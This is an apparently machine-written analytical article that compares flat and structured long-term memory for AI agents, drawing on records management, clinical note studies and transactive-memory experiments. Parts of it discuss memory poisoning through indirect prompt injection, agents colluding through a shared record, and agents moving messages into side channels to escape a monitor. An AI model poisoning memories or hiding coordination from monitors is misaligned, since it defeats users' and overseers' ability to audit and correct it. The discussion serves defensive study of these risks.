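# Long-term memory for AI agents: structured project records and flat memory files as oversight record and attack surface

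## Two ways to give an agent a long-term memory

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a task, takes an action such as editing a file or sending an email, reads the result and chooses its next action. Many agents also keep notes, called external memory, that they read back in later sessions. These notes are stored outside the model's weights (the numbers learned in training).

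How an agent keeps its notes matters for safety as well as convenience. Someone investigating why an agent changed a payment system can look for the reason in its notes, and an attacker who gets a false line into them may change what the agent does later. The designs in use range between two forms. A flat memory file, such as MEMORY.md, is free text that the agent edits in place and its software loads whole or in large part. A structured project record stores separate typed entries (a decision, an issue, an attempt, a fix) with fields such as author, time, source and status.

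### What an agent loses between sessions

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, which are short pieces of words. A session is a stretch of work that begins with a fresh window. Nothing that happens in a session changes the model's weights, so the next session starts with the same model but without the earlier conversation. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that on Monday retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

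UT Austin's lecture slides *Repository memory* give a more specific example. An agent wrote a line of code that gets a project's root folder from the version-control program git. On some Windows machines, git returns a path that Python cannot resolve. The user and the agent spent forty minutes on the problem, including one wrong fix and one revert. Two days later, an agent in a new session wrote the same line.

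Agents can also lose information within a long session. When the history outgrows the context window, the software replaces older parts with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Each round drops rare details. In a hypothetical example from Du, a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly survives one summary but is gone by the third. A larger window postpones this loss, but models recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks across several sessions, agents with an active memory completed over 80 per cent of tasks, while agents with only a long context completed about 45 per cent.

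### The cycle of writing and reading

Two functions describe any external memory. The notation here adapts Du's:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1},\ \text{session } t)$$

$$c_t = R(M_{t-1},\ \text{task})$$

The index *t* numbers the sessions, and $M_{t-1}$ is everything in the memory when session *t* begins. The reading rule R takes that content and the current task and yields $c_t$, the text that goes from memory into the context window. The writing rule U takes the old memory and the events of session *t* and yields the new memory, $M_t$. Du updates the memory at every step rather than once per session, and stresses that U may summarise, merge, resolve contradictions or delete as well as add.

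The two lines are coupled because the agent's actions in session *t* depend partly on $c_t$. Old memory therefore reaches new memory directly, when U carries some entries over, and indirectly, when U writes up a session that those entries influenced. Suppose $M_{t-1}$ holds a false statement about a tool. U may copy the statement into $M_t$, and the agent may also act on it and store the outcome as new experience. Deleting the original statement later removes neither the copy nor the stored outcome.

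U also affects how much evidence survives. In another of Du's examples, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent saves the rule that the user prefers day before month. This rule is a stored abstraction, meaning something the agent inferred from events and saved, not a record of the events themselves. If the memory keeps the rule but drops the corrections, nobody can check the rule against them.

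### Flat memory files in current use

In the simplest flat design, U is the agent's own edit to a text, and R loads the whole text. Deployed systems now differ somewhat from this design.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two kinds of memory file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, people write one kind, CLAUDE.md, to give standing instructions such as build commands and coding conventions. Claude Code loads the whole file at the start of every session, up to 4 MiB, but Anthropic advises keeping it under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less well. Claude Code adds the text to the conversation as a message and does not enforce the instructions. If two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

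The other kind is automatic memory, which Claude writes and which is on by default. It is stored on one machine, in a folder outside the project's repository. Each memory has its own topic file and a line in an index file, MEMORY.md. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first, and Claude opens topic files only when it needs them. When the index nears this limit, Claude gets a reminder suggesting that it merge or drop stale entries. If the index exceeds the limit, Claude gets an error message with an instruction to rewrite it. Memory files remain until Claude or the user edits or deletes them. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period, so the transcript that would show where a memory came from may be deleted while the memory remains.

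Claude Code's flat memory files are gaining some structure. In April 2026 Anthropic still described the topic files as free-form notes on subjects like debugging. Each file now has a type (user, feedback, project or reference), and Claude Code records the time of the last write in any file that has a header for such fields.

AGENTS.md is a shared format for the same purpose as CLAUDE.md. It is written in Markdown, a light notation for headings and lists in plain text, and has no required fields. If a project has several of these files, the instructions closest to the edited file take precedence. The format's official site counts more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026 in projects without a CLAUDE.md. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026)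 cites a census that found agent instructions in 26.3 per cent of 22,854 popular repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. Developers edit these files often, and the commit histories in *Agent READMEs* (2025) resemble those of configuration files more than those of documentation. Even files that are edited often can fall behind the code, a problem researchers call context rot.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, USER.md holds the user's preferences, and dated files hold daily notes. The software loads MEMORY.md and USER.md at the start of a session, up to a size limit, and the agent mostly uses search to find the daily notes. Before compaction, a hidden turn reminds the agent to save anything important. Later, a scheduled background process called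 "dreaming" uses fixed rules to select material from the notes, has a model merge it into MEMORY.md, and leaves a summary of the changes for people to read.

OpenClaw keeps a database behind these text files. According to its *Memory architecture*, the database stores the provenance of each indexed entry, meaning who or what supplied it, when, and from which evidence. OpenClaw sorts origins into four classes: the owner, the agent, the system, and untrusted sources such as web pages or strangers in a group chat. The model cannot change a label by writing prose, and dreaming never promotes untrusted material. However, handwritten notes and the agent's direct edits may have no entry-level origin, according to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*. MEMORY.md also has only one trust label, so a single write from a tainted turn can stop the entire file from loading automatically.

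### A structured record: PROJECTMEM

Malo and Qiu (2026), in *PROJECTMEM*, describe an open-source memory for coding agents that starts from the opposite end. Its core is an append-only log, a record to which the software adds entries without changing or deleting any. Each entry is an event of one of five types:

| Event | What it holds | Special field |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A problem that someone opens | Issue number |
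| Attempt | A try at solving the issue | Outcome: worked, failed or partial |
| Fix | A confirmed solution, which closes the issue | Issue number |
| Decision | A choice of design or product | The earlier entry it replaces, if any |
| Note | A lasting warning or setup detail | None |

Every event also has an identifier, a time and a free-text description, and may name a file and a version of the code. The agent normally reads a summary instead of the full log. The software computes this summary from the log after each write, using fixed rules and no language model. The summary lists every decision still in force, the ten latest notes, and every issue with its fix and its three latest failed or partial attempts. Before editing a file, the agent can also request an advisory check that returns recent failed attempts on that file.

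A new decision reverses an old one by including its identifier. This explicit link, called supersession, marks the older entry as replaced, but the log keeps it. When the software computes the summary, it leaves out every entry that has been replaced in this way. If decision C replaces B and B had replaced A, only C appears in the summary. If the team then returns to A's choice, it must write a new decision, because A remains retired. A search still finds retired entries and labels them. The software doesn't infer from the wording that two decisions conflict, so if the writer omits the link, both stay in the summary.

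The log is weaker evidence than "append-only" may suggest. It is an ordinary text file that anyone with access can edit by hand, and agents can skip writes they were instructed to make. The log also has no field for who wrote each entry, so Malo and Qiu could not separate the agents' entries from the developers' in their own data.

Malo and Qiu's evaluation tested feasibility. Over six months of their own work on two machines, they collected 3,228 events from 27 projects, 42 per cent of them from one project. Of the 427 issues with a recorded fix, 86 had at least one failed attempt before the fix, and the check might have used those histories. On an artificial log of 1,500 events, rewriting the check cut its running time from 42 seconds to 79 milliseconds. Malo and Qiu did not measure how often the check gave a warning, whether agents heeded it, or whether it prevented any repeated failures.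 They also did not compare agents using the log with agents using a flat file.

Malo and Qiu's data on the supersession link are their most useful for the comparison with flat files. During three months when the link existed but the agents' instructions did not mention it, only 9 of 390 decisions used it, 8 of them in one project within six hours. An outside user complained that summaries were full of contradictory decisions with no sign of which was current. After Malo and Qiu described the link in the instructions, agents used it unprompted in both of two scripted tests, but only 4 of the next 119 decisions in the field had one. The rate of omission can't be calculated from these counts because nobody knows how many of the decisions reversed an earlier one. The counts do give reason to doubt that agents will fill in a field just because it exists.

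The summary can also grow until it resembles the large flat file it was meant to replace. In one project with 101 standing decisions, it reached about 120,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 tokens.

### Vector stores, linked notes and graphs

Many systems fall between a text file and a typed log. A vector store turns each memory into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the few entries numerically closest to the query. Du points out that such a store scales to millions of entries but loses the relations between them, so it can find the most similar entries but not what caused what. Mem0, a widely cited system of this kind, uses a language model to decide whether a new fact should add to, update or delete an old one. In A-MEM, a model writes notes and links them to one another. Zep keeps a graph, which is a network of facts and relations with dates. When a model judges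 that newer information contradicts a relation, Zep marks the old relation as invalid but keeps it available.

Here a model detects when a decision has been reversed, whereas PROJECTMEM relies on the writer of the decision to flag it. This catches reversals that nobody flagged, but it adds a new source of error. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) raises this objection to Supermemory, a vector store with typed links between versions of a fact. It argues that a model infers the links with no audit trail, and that one wrong link silently corrupts the chain of versions. Among more structured systems, *MoM* (2026) keeps the current state of each fact on top of a ledger of where it came from, and *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (2026) stores a project's history as a typed graph with supersession links.

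Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open coding agents and found a similar range of designs. Five had no memory that lasted across sessions. In Cline and Gemini CLI, the model writes its own standing instructions; in Codex CLI, a background process extracts memories from past sessions and prunes stale ones. The agents also differed in how they handle the conversation. Aider overwrites the old messages in its working list with a summary, while OpenHands keeps every event and gives the model a shortened view, so a person can still replay the whole session.

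### Six properties under one word

"Structure" bundles at least six properties, and a system can have any of them without the rest:

- Typed fields: an entry has set places for particular information, so that software can list, say, all failed attempts.
- Status and supersession: an entry is marked as current or retired, and a link leads to its replacement.
- Provenance: the entry's origin travels with it.
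- Retained history: old versions survive a change.
- Selective reading: the agent loads only the part of the memory that bears on its task.
- Write control: some rule or person decides who may add or change an entry.

A text file under version control already has several of these. Git keeps each committed version with a date and a named author, and a team can require a colleague's review before a change takes effect. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) cites these features to argue for using git as the agent's memory. Guo, who wrote a tool based on the idea, concedes that plain git leaves a large gap because the reasons for a change, including the options the team rejected, often stay in chat transcripts that git never receives. Guo's tool copies the sessions into an append-only ledger and links them to the resulting code.

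Agents can read selectively and keep a history in plain text files, without special software, as long as they follow a convention. In the course behind UT Austin's slides, current rules go in AGENTS.md, which agents load every session. The reasons behind the rules go in HISTORY.md, a dated file that agents add to at the bottom and search only when they need it.

| Property | Text file in git | Claude Code's automatic memory | OpenClaw | PROJECTMEM |
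|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed fields | None required | Type and time of last write | Mostly in a database beside the text | Five event types |
| Supersession | Replaced text visible in the change history | Claude edits or deletes old text | A model merges and retires entries, within fixed rules | Explicit link, if the writer adds it |
| Provenance | Author and date of each commit | Time of last write | Origin class; source sessions for tracked entries | Time, sometimes file and code version; no author |
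| Retained history | All committed versions | Session transcripts, for a limited time | Backups of automatic rewrites | All events |
| Selective reading | Usually loads whole | Index first, topic files on demand | Core files first, notes by search | Summary first, log by search |
| Write control | Review, if the team requires it | Claude and the user write freely | Rules for promotion; direct edits remain possible | Agents and developers append freely |

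PROJECTMEM is the most structured design in the table, but apart from Claude Code's automatic memory, it has the least write control of the four. Systems can add write control separately, as in *MemoSync* (2026), where a developer reviews each memory the agent proposes before it enters the store and can restore retired ones. An experiment that replaces a flat file with a structured record may change all six properties at once, so a difference in results does not by itself show which property caused it.

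### One reversed decision in both forms

Take an invented case. On 2 March a team decides that its shop will use payment interface A, because A allows partial refunds. On 20 May the team switches to interface B, after an incident in which A charged a customer twice. In a flat memory file the agent edits one line:

```
2 March:  Payments: use interface A.
20 May:   Payments: use interface B.
```

Only the later line remains in the file. A structured record keeps two entries. The version here has the author and source fields that PROJECTMEM lacks:

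```
D1 | decision | 2 March | author: Ana | source: design review
     Use payment interface A; it allows partial refunds.

D2 | decision | 20 May  | author: Ben | source: incident report 14
     supersedes: D1
     Use payment interface B; A can charge twice after a timeout.
```

An agent that starts work in June gets nearly the same thing from either memory. The flat file gives it "use interface B", and the summary of the record gives it the text of D2. D2 also includes a reason, which may stop the agent from proposing A again when someone next asks for partial refunds, but the line in the flat file could have included a reason too.

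The two formats differ much more for an auditor. Suppose the auditor finds code from April that calls interface A and asks whether the agent broke a rule. Judging from the flat file alone, the agent seems to have broken one, because the file doesn't show that the team ever chose A. The structured record shows that D1 was in force from 2 March to 20 May, so the April code followed the decision in force at the time, and the auditor can ask Ben for the incident report. If the flat file was under version control, the auditor can recover the April text and the name and date on each change, but would find the report only if someone had cited it. Claude Code stores its automatic memory outside the repository by default, so the project's git history would not contain those changes.

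Either form can fail when a decision is reversed. The agent may add a line about B to the flat file without removing the line about A, or add D2 to the record without linking it to D1. In both cases the next agent reads two incompatible instructions, though the dates in the record at least suggest which is newer. If nobody writes down the reversal, both memories still list A as the current choice. A reader also can't tell from the record whether the incident report was accurate, or whether the agent that wrote the April code had read D1.

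### The four outcomes

Error propagation is the effect of a wrong entry in $M_{t-1}$ on what the agent later does and writes, compared with what it would have done and written without the error. If A never had the double-charging fault, the damage from D2 includes the needless switch, any later notes that repeat the claim, and whatever remains of these after someone corrects D2.

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content stored in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. A common route is indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page, that it follows as if they were its user's. A poisoned entry has to pass through both functions of the cycle and then influence the agent, so for a single entry and a single later task the chance of success is a product:

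$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{read} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{read})$$

Write control and provenance checks can lower the first factor. Selective reading can lower the second, but it can also raise it, because a search may return a hostile entry exactly when it is relevant. Experiments in which researchers poison an agent's memory do not always measure all three factors.

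Auditability is how well a person can establish from the record what was known, where it came from and what it caused. The payment record clearly shows what the team had decided and where the decision came from. It would also need to link each entry to the actions of the agents that read it to show what the decision caused.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that goes against the rules or interests they were set to serve. A shared memory lets agents leave each other messages, even if they cannot talk directly, but it also supports ordinary teamwork. In research on human groups, a transactive memory system is the way members divide up what to remember, together with their knowledge of who knows what. A team of agents that shares a project record may come to work similarly. Heavy use of a shared memory is therefore weak evidence of collusion until someone establishes which rule or interest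 the agents' cooperation went against.

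## What records management requires, and how human records fail in practice

Offices and hospitals have long kept shared records both as free text and as entries with set fields. Records management is the profession that decides what an organisation must keep as evidence, in what form and for how long. Its international standard, ISO 15489, can be used to assess an agent's memory, and studies of people at work give an idea of how often real records fall short of it.

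### What makes a note a record

Part 1 of ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016) defines a record as information that an organisation or person creates or receives and keeps as evidence and as an asset when meeting legal obligations or doing business. Records differ from other information because they serve as evidence and rely on metadata, the structured information that lets people manage and use records over time.

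The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record* describes four qualities a record needs before anyone can trust it. Authenticity means the record is what it is presented as, and its named author made it at the stated time. Reliability means its contents give a full and accurate account of the facts. Integrity means it is complete and unaltered, with any authorised additions marked as such. Usability means people can find it, open it and follow its links to related records.

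A record can have some of these qualities without the others. In the invented payment case, Ben may really have written entry D2 on 20 May, and nobody may have touched it since, yet the incident report behind it may be wrong. D2 would then be authentic and intact but unreliable. The two versions of that memory compare as follows:

| Quality | Flat line: "use interface B" | Structured entry D2 |
|---|---|---|
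| Authenticity | Shows neither writer nor date, unless git has them | Names Ben and 20 May, if whoever filled in the fields did so truthfully |
| Reliability | Gives no grounds for the choice | Cites incident report 14, which a reader can check |
| Integrity | Replaced the line about A without a trace in the file | Leaves D1 in place and links to it |
| Usability | Loads at once, with nothing to search | Needs a summary or a search, but leads to related entries |

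Records managers use metadata and classification, among other practices, to secure these qualities. Metadata supplies the context that the text leaves out: who made the record, in which process, and how it relates to other records. Classification sorts activities and records into categories under agreed rules, so that a reader can find everything about one activity together. PROJECTMEM's five event types are a small classification scheme, although they group entries by kind (issue, attempt, fix), while records managers more often group them by activity (payments, refunds).

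A record also needs fixed content to serve as evidence. Business software keeps changing its data, and the International Council on Archives' *Records in Business Systems* (2019) warns that this makes it hard to capture fixed records. A memory file that an agent rewrites has the same problem, unless the agent's software saves the text loaded in each session or keeps every version of the file.

The last practice is planned disposal, which ISO calls disposition. An organization keeps, destroys or transfers records under a written authority that states which action applies to which records. Disposal limits cost and the amount of personal data at risk, but it conflicts with permanent logs and with legal duties to log what some AI systems do. The order of deletion also matters, because Claude Code's session transcripts can be deleted before the memories based on them.

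A working note lacks most of these qualities because its writer already knows where it came from, needs only the current state, and replaces the text when the work moves on. This becomes a problem when someone without that background, such as an auditor or an agent in a new session, has to rely on the note. An entry like D2 can serve such readers better if someone fills in the fields truthfully and adds the link, which people often fail to do.

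### How much of a medical note is copied

Health records suit the comparison because clinicians keep both free-text notes and structured lists about the same patients. The most common free-text note is the progress note, a doctor's regular account of a patient's condition and treatment plan.

In *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017), Wang and colleagues analysed 23,630 notes by 460 medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and hospitalists (doctors who work only with inpatients). The record software tracked which characters the writers typed, copied from elsewhere or imported through a template. According to ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, writers typed 18 per cent of the text in a typical note, copied 46 per cent and imported 36 per cent. The researchers' conference abstract, *How Original*, gives the same figure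 for typing but 50 per cent for copying and 33 per cent for imports. Imported text includes new laboratory results, so untyped text can still be up to date.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured duplication across a whole health system. A program slid a ten-word window along each note and marked the words as duplicates if the same sequence had already appeared in that patient's record. It covered 104 million notes, written at Penn Medicine from 2015 to 2020 about nearly two million patients. The notes contained 33 billion words, of which 50.1 per cent were duplicates.

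The true share of duplicated text is probably higher, because the method misses paraphrases. The measured share rose from 33.0 per cent of text written in 2015 to 54.2 per cent of text written in 2020, but this trend is less certain, because the collection starts in January 2015 and notes from that first year had few earlier notes to match.

Steinkamp and colleagues blame the record's design more than clinicians' habits. The software requires a new document for each encounter and each author. A doctor who wants a lasting fact to stay visible has to copy it into the newest note, since few colleagues have time to read the old ones. About 54 per cent of the duplicate text came from the same author's earlier writing, and 46 per cent from someone else's. Such a record resembles an append-only log without PROJECTMEM's computed summary, and clinicians summarise it by hand.

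Copying also helps limit what Steinkamp and colleagues call scatter, the number of notes a reader must open to find 500 words of new text. Notes of telephone calls contain little duplication but average only 42 new words, so a reader needs about twelve of them. A hospital admission note averages 798 new words, so one is enough. Most types of note had either high duplication or high scatter, and a ban on copying would probably reduce duplication but increase scatter.

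They propose a shared document that clinicians edit in place while the software keeps every earlier version. This is closer to a text file in git than to a log of separate entries. The medical evidence therefore favours keeping one current version that everyone reads, along with its history. Structured records and flat files can both provide this, so the evidence doesn't simply favour structured records.

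### Errors in copied text

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of copied text in residents' notes at one intensive care unit rose from 42 to 56 per cent between 2017 and 2022. A single reviewer took a random sample of 180 residents' notes from 2022, excluded seven, and compared the copied passages in the other 173 with medication records, orders and radiology reports from the 24 hours before each note was final. The reviewer found 521 errors, with at least one in 149 notes (86 per cent).

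Most of these (320) were omissions, where the note left out something that had happened. Another 143 were errors of commission, where the note described a different action from the one staff took. The remaining 58 were temporal errors, where a statement had been true but no longer was. In one example, the copied text still listed a heart drug as being stopped after the team had restarted it.

Only temporal errors became more frequent as the share of copied text rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is perfect). Temporal errors also became slightly more frequent the longer the patient had been in hospital. The reviewer checked no typed text, so the study can't show that copying causes more errors than typing. It gives some support to the narrower claim that copying keeps statements in the record after they stop being true.

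The overall error rate is less useful because it varies with what reviewers count. Grattan and colleagues found about three times as many errors per note as an earlier study had. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a review of AI in critical care, cites an audit that found errors in 58 per cent of notes with copied content.

In interviews for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians admitted forgetting to update information they had copied, especially in hectic settings. Steinkamp and colleagues add that a copied error may spread until nobody can correct it, because there are too many copies and no way to mark a statement as wrong. They didn't count such cases, but a simple calculation supports their concern. If a correction has a 90 per cent chance of reaching each copy, independently of the others, it has only a 35 per cent chance of reaching all ten copies of an error ($0.9^{10}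 \approx 0.35$).

### Structured lists are mostly right and often incomplete

The problem list is the nearest medical counterpart to a structured project record. It holds a patient's main conditions as separate entries, often coded so that software can, for instance, check whether a new drug is safe for the patient.

*Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity* tested the problem lists of emergency patients with heart failure across 37 groups of diseases. In 24 of the groups, more than 90 per cent of the listed diagnoses were correct. But the lists missed an average of 1.7 groups per patient and were least accurate for common conditions. Only a third of the patients whose list did not show uncomplicated high blood pressure were free of it. For common conditions, a missing entry was therefore poor evidence that the patient did not have the disease.

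The lists also fill up with minor or inactive problems, and practitioners disagree about what belongs on them, according to *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record*. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* cites its team's earlier observations of and interviews with 63 clinicians, and describes a "tragedy of the commons" in which clinicians who found the lists incomplete stopped updating them, which made the lists worse and led more colleagues to give up.

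Any field that marks an entry as current has the same weakness. Suppose that a team has since reversed a share $r$ of its decisions, and that the writers of the record marked a share $c$ of those reversals. Of the decisions that still appear current, the share that is out of date is

$$s = \frac{r(1-c)}{1-rc}$$

The numerator is the number of unmarked reversals, and the denominator is the number of decisions still displayed. If the team reversed 30 per cent of its decisions and the writers marked 80 per cent of the reversals, about 8 per cent of the displayed decisions are out of date. If the writers marked only 20 per cent of the reversals, the share is about 26 per cent, hardly better than the 30 per cent that would result from marking none.

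The same formula applies to a flat file if $c$ is the share of reversals after which the agent removes the old line. A supersession link therefore reduces stale instructions only if it leads writers to mark more reversals than they would by editing text. PROJECTMEM's field data don't show whether it does. Graph memories depend on correct capture in the same way.

Organisations can raise the rate of capture. An earlier single-site trial by the same researchers as the multi-site trial used software to infer missing diagnoses from other data. If a patient had high blood sugar and took the diabetes drug metformin but had no diabetes entry, the software prompted the clinician to add one. Additions to the lists rose by 300 per cent for the 17 conditions covered. *Standardized Neonatal ICU Progress Note Template and Feedback System* reports that a neonatal intensive care unit raised full compliance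 with seven documentation requirements from 35 to 81 per cent by combining a standard note template with audits, feedback and training. The result doesn't show what the template would have done alone.

### Why people go back to free text

Entering structured records takes time, and the person doing it often gains little from it. *Assessing the accuracy of an inter-institutional automated patient-specific health problem list* identifies manual entry and continual upkeep as among the main barriers to using coded lists.

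*Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) describes 11 lasting workarounds in one department of a Dutch hospital, more than two years after it had introduced a new record system. The findings come from interviews with 17 people and observation of six users. One physician had spent two hours entering a patient's data in the proper fields, and said that simply writing it down took ten minutes. Staff left fields empty, put information in free-text notes, and kept their own Word and Excel files. The person using a workaround got most of the expected benefits, while patients, colleagues and researchers bore many of the risks.

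The free-text notes then made it hard to get an overview of a patient. One physician, faced with perhaps one or two hundred notes for a patient, compared them to a roll of toilet paper with all the sheets torn off, and kept a private Word file to get that overview.

Staff also put false data in the fields. A physician described making up an answer to get past a screen that blocked a prescription. A nurse who emptied a catheter bag at 11 pm recorded the time as 9.59 pm, because the system closed the day at 10. Support staff reported that colleagues shared logins, which puts the wrong name on an entry. An auditor can see that a field is empty, but cannot tell from the record that a plausible time or author is false. Boonstra and colleagues asked about types of workaround, not their frequency, so the study does not show how common these practices are.

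Civil servants have behaved much like the clinicians. In 2015 Sir Alex Allan wrote the UK government's *Review of Government Digital Records*, after meeting the records teams of most major departments. Departments had bought formal records systems and relied on officials to pick out important documents and save them there. Saving a document usually meant filling in extra fields, and officials often found their own files more easily on a shared or personal drive. Allan called the process burdensome and compliance poor. Most of the data survived, but much of it sat on drives and in inboxes, mixed with duplicates and often without useful titles, subjects or dates.

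The Cabinet Office's *Better Information for Better Government* (2017), the government's response to Allan, contrasts digital filing with paper filing. Filing paper was part of officials' work, supported by clerks and strict naming rules, whereas digital filing was an extra task that took them away from their work. The consequences emerged years later, when departments gave incomplete evidence to inquiries and courts and then found more material.

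These reports rely on officials' accounts, so they are better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is. Other administrations have had similar problems. The US National Archives told Allan that asking individuals to file public records had failed, and that it was now committed to automation. The Scottish Government's *Key recommendations* include cutting back the network drives that staff use outside the formal system. The Cabinet Office also considered keeping everything by default, so that staff would not have to file records. It rejected the idea, mainly because data-protection law limits how long departments may keep personal data, but also because old files need continual upkeep to remain readable.

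These studies clearly show that poor entry removes much of the benefit of structured records. They provide less evidence that structured records are better than free text when people make the entries carefully. The neonatal unit improved compliance with its own template, and none of the studies compared the two forms while holding the quality of entry constant.

### How far the comparison carries over to agents

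The labour of entering records should matter far less for an agent than for people. An agent doesn't tire and can complete ten fields in seconds, and the surrounding software can add the time, session and file version without using the model. Some human motives for overfilling records also don't apply. In *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, surgical staff blame billing rules for much of the excess in their notes, and a coding agent has no such rules to satisfy.

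But agents may not make the entries even when doing so takes little effort, as PROJECTMEM's rarely used supersession link suggests. Filing competes with the task for the model's attention and context window space, and an agent may fail to detect that a new decision reverses an old one.

The larger difference is that a language model can write a false entry that reads as well as a true one. Hospitals now have some evidence on this from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians check 356 drafts from a 2024 pilot. They found omissions in 18 per cent of the drafts and invented content in 11.5 per cent, and rated errors in 5.3 per cent as a serious risk if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Physicians left 14.9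 per cent of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a larger test by Asgari and colleagues, who found invented content in 1.47 per cent of 12,999 sentences and omissions in 3.45 per cent. These rates are lower partly because errors were counted per sentence, not per note. Current models may do better than the scribes of 2024, but even at a small rate per entry, errors accumulate in a memory with thousands of entries.

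AI drafting may also reduce copying. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, compared notes from 14 emergency departments. Copied content appeared in 9.4 per cent of the AI-assisted notes and 18.3 per cent of the others. Clinicians chose when to use the tool, so the two sets of notes may have differed in other ways. The comparison also did not cover factual accuracy. An organisation that replaces human note-takers with models may get less outdated copied text but more made-up content.

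Errors in an agent's memory are also more serious than errors in human records. A doctor who reads a stale note can examine the patient, ask a colleague or remember the previous day. An agent in a new session can check an entry against the code or another source, but only if something prompts it to.

### What the human evidence predicts

How far an error spreads should depend more on the number of copies than on the file format. If each session restates earlier conclusions, stale statements should build up as they do in progress notes, whether the memory is a text file or a set of typed entries. A record that stores each fact in one place and computes its summary from there should be easier to correct, but every reader is exposed to the same mistake until someone corrects it. One of the Dutch physicians described antibiotic orders without an end date, which stayed active in the system after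 the patient had probably stopped the drug and then affected later prescriptions. Structured memory should leave fewer copies of an error behind, but an uncorrected error in a current entry may do as much damage as one in a flat file, or more if agents trust the entry because it looks official.

These studies support weaker predictions about memory poisoning, because the people in them were saving time and nobody was attacking the record. They do suggest which provenance fields could help. A field that the writer fills in is reliable only if the writer is honest, as the catheter times show, and a field that the software fills in from a login fails when people share logins. Origin labels are therefore likely to protect a memory only if the software sets them and an attacker can't act under a trusted identity. Copying is another danger, because when one clinician copies another's words, they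 appear in a new note under the copier's name. An agent could lose the label in the same way when it summarises a hostile web page in its own notes, so the label has to stay with the content through every rewrite.

The clearest advantage of structured records should be that they are easier to audit, for the reasons the payment case illustrates. But the gaps in problem lists suggest that auditors should be able to rely on what a record contains much more than on what it lacks. If no entry mentions a failed test, the agent may have run no such test or may have failed to record it. Grattan and colleagues could find errors only because the hospital kept medication records and orders separately from the notes. An auditor of agents needs a similar second source, such as a command log that the software writes without the model's help, and should check a sample of entries against it.

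The human evidence on collusion is little more than an analogy with shadow systems. Staff who found the official record awkward moved their real working information into Word files and free-text comments. Agents that coordinate through a project record could likewise move to its description fields or to ordinary files, either because the typed fields don't fit the work or to escape a monitor. A monitor that reads only the typed fields would miss what they write there. Finding such a side channel would not show why the agents used it, and staff in the hospital and the civil service usually did so for convenience.

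## Experiments on people who rely on shared or external memory

Teams never write down much of what they know, because members remember different things and ask one another. Psychologists have run experiments on this arrangement since the 1980s. More recently, they have tampered with notes that people saved for themselves, which is the closest human parallel to memory poisoning. These experiments support firmer conclusions about causes than the studies of hospital notes do, but their tasks are much simpler than real work.

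### A directory of who knows what

The theory of transactive memory goes back to a 1985 chapter by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues, and Wegner (1987), in *Transactive Memory*, developed it further. A single person's memory takes information in (encoding), keeps it (storage) and finds it again (retrieval). The members of a couple or a team can divide all three:

- Encoding: members learn which subjects belong to whom, and pass new information to the person responsible.
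- Storage: that person keeps the details, while the others keep only a label for the subject and the person's name.
- Retrieval: someone who needs the details looks up the label and asks.

The labels and names form a directory of who knows what. In the invented payment team, Ana can forget the contents of the incident report but needs to remember that Ben knows them.

People first judge who knows what from stereotypes about age or sex and then improve on them, according to *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991). They agree on duties, such as one partner handling the bills, and notice who seems better informed. They also infer knowledge from access, so they ask whoever took the phone call about a party for the details. Much of this process is guesswork, and a team can agree on a directory of who knows what that is wrong. *Transactive Memory Systems in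 Organizations* therefore separates a directory's accuracy (whether members are right about one another's expertise) from its sharedness (whether they have the same picture of it).

Wegner and colleagues compare people to separate computers that each keep a short list of what the others hold, because people cannot read from and write to one common store as some computers can. The theory applies fairly directly to agents with private memories, which are in the same position as people. Agents that share one project record do have a common store, but a model can read only part of a large store at once. It still needs an index or a search to find the right entry, and this serves as a directory.

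### Couples and strangers

The best-known test of the theory used 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. Wegner and colleagues kept some couples together and paired members of the others with strangers of the opposite sex. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences, each with an underlined word or phrase from one of seven subjects, such as food, history or television. The experimenters told some pairs which partner should remember which subjects and gave the other pairs no such assignment. All the pairs expected to be tested together, but after five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, each person wrote down the underlined items alone. The pair's score was the number of items that at least one partner recalled.

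| | No subjects assigned | Subjects assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Pairs of strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

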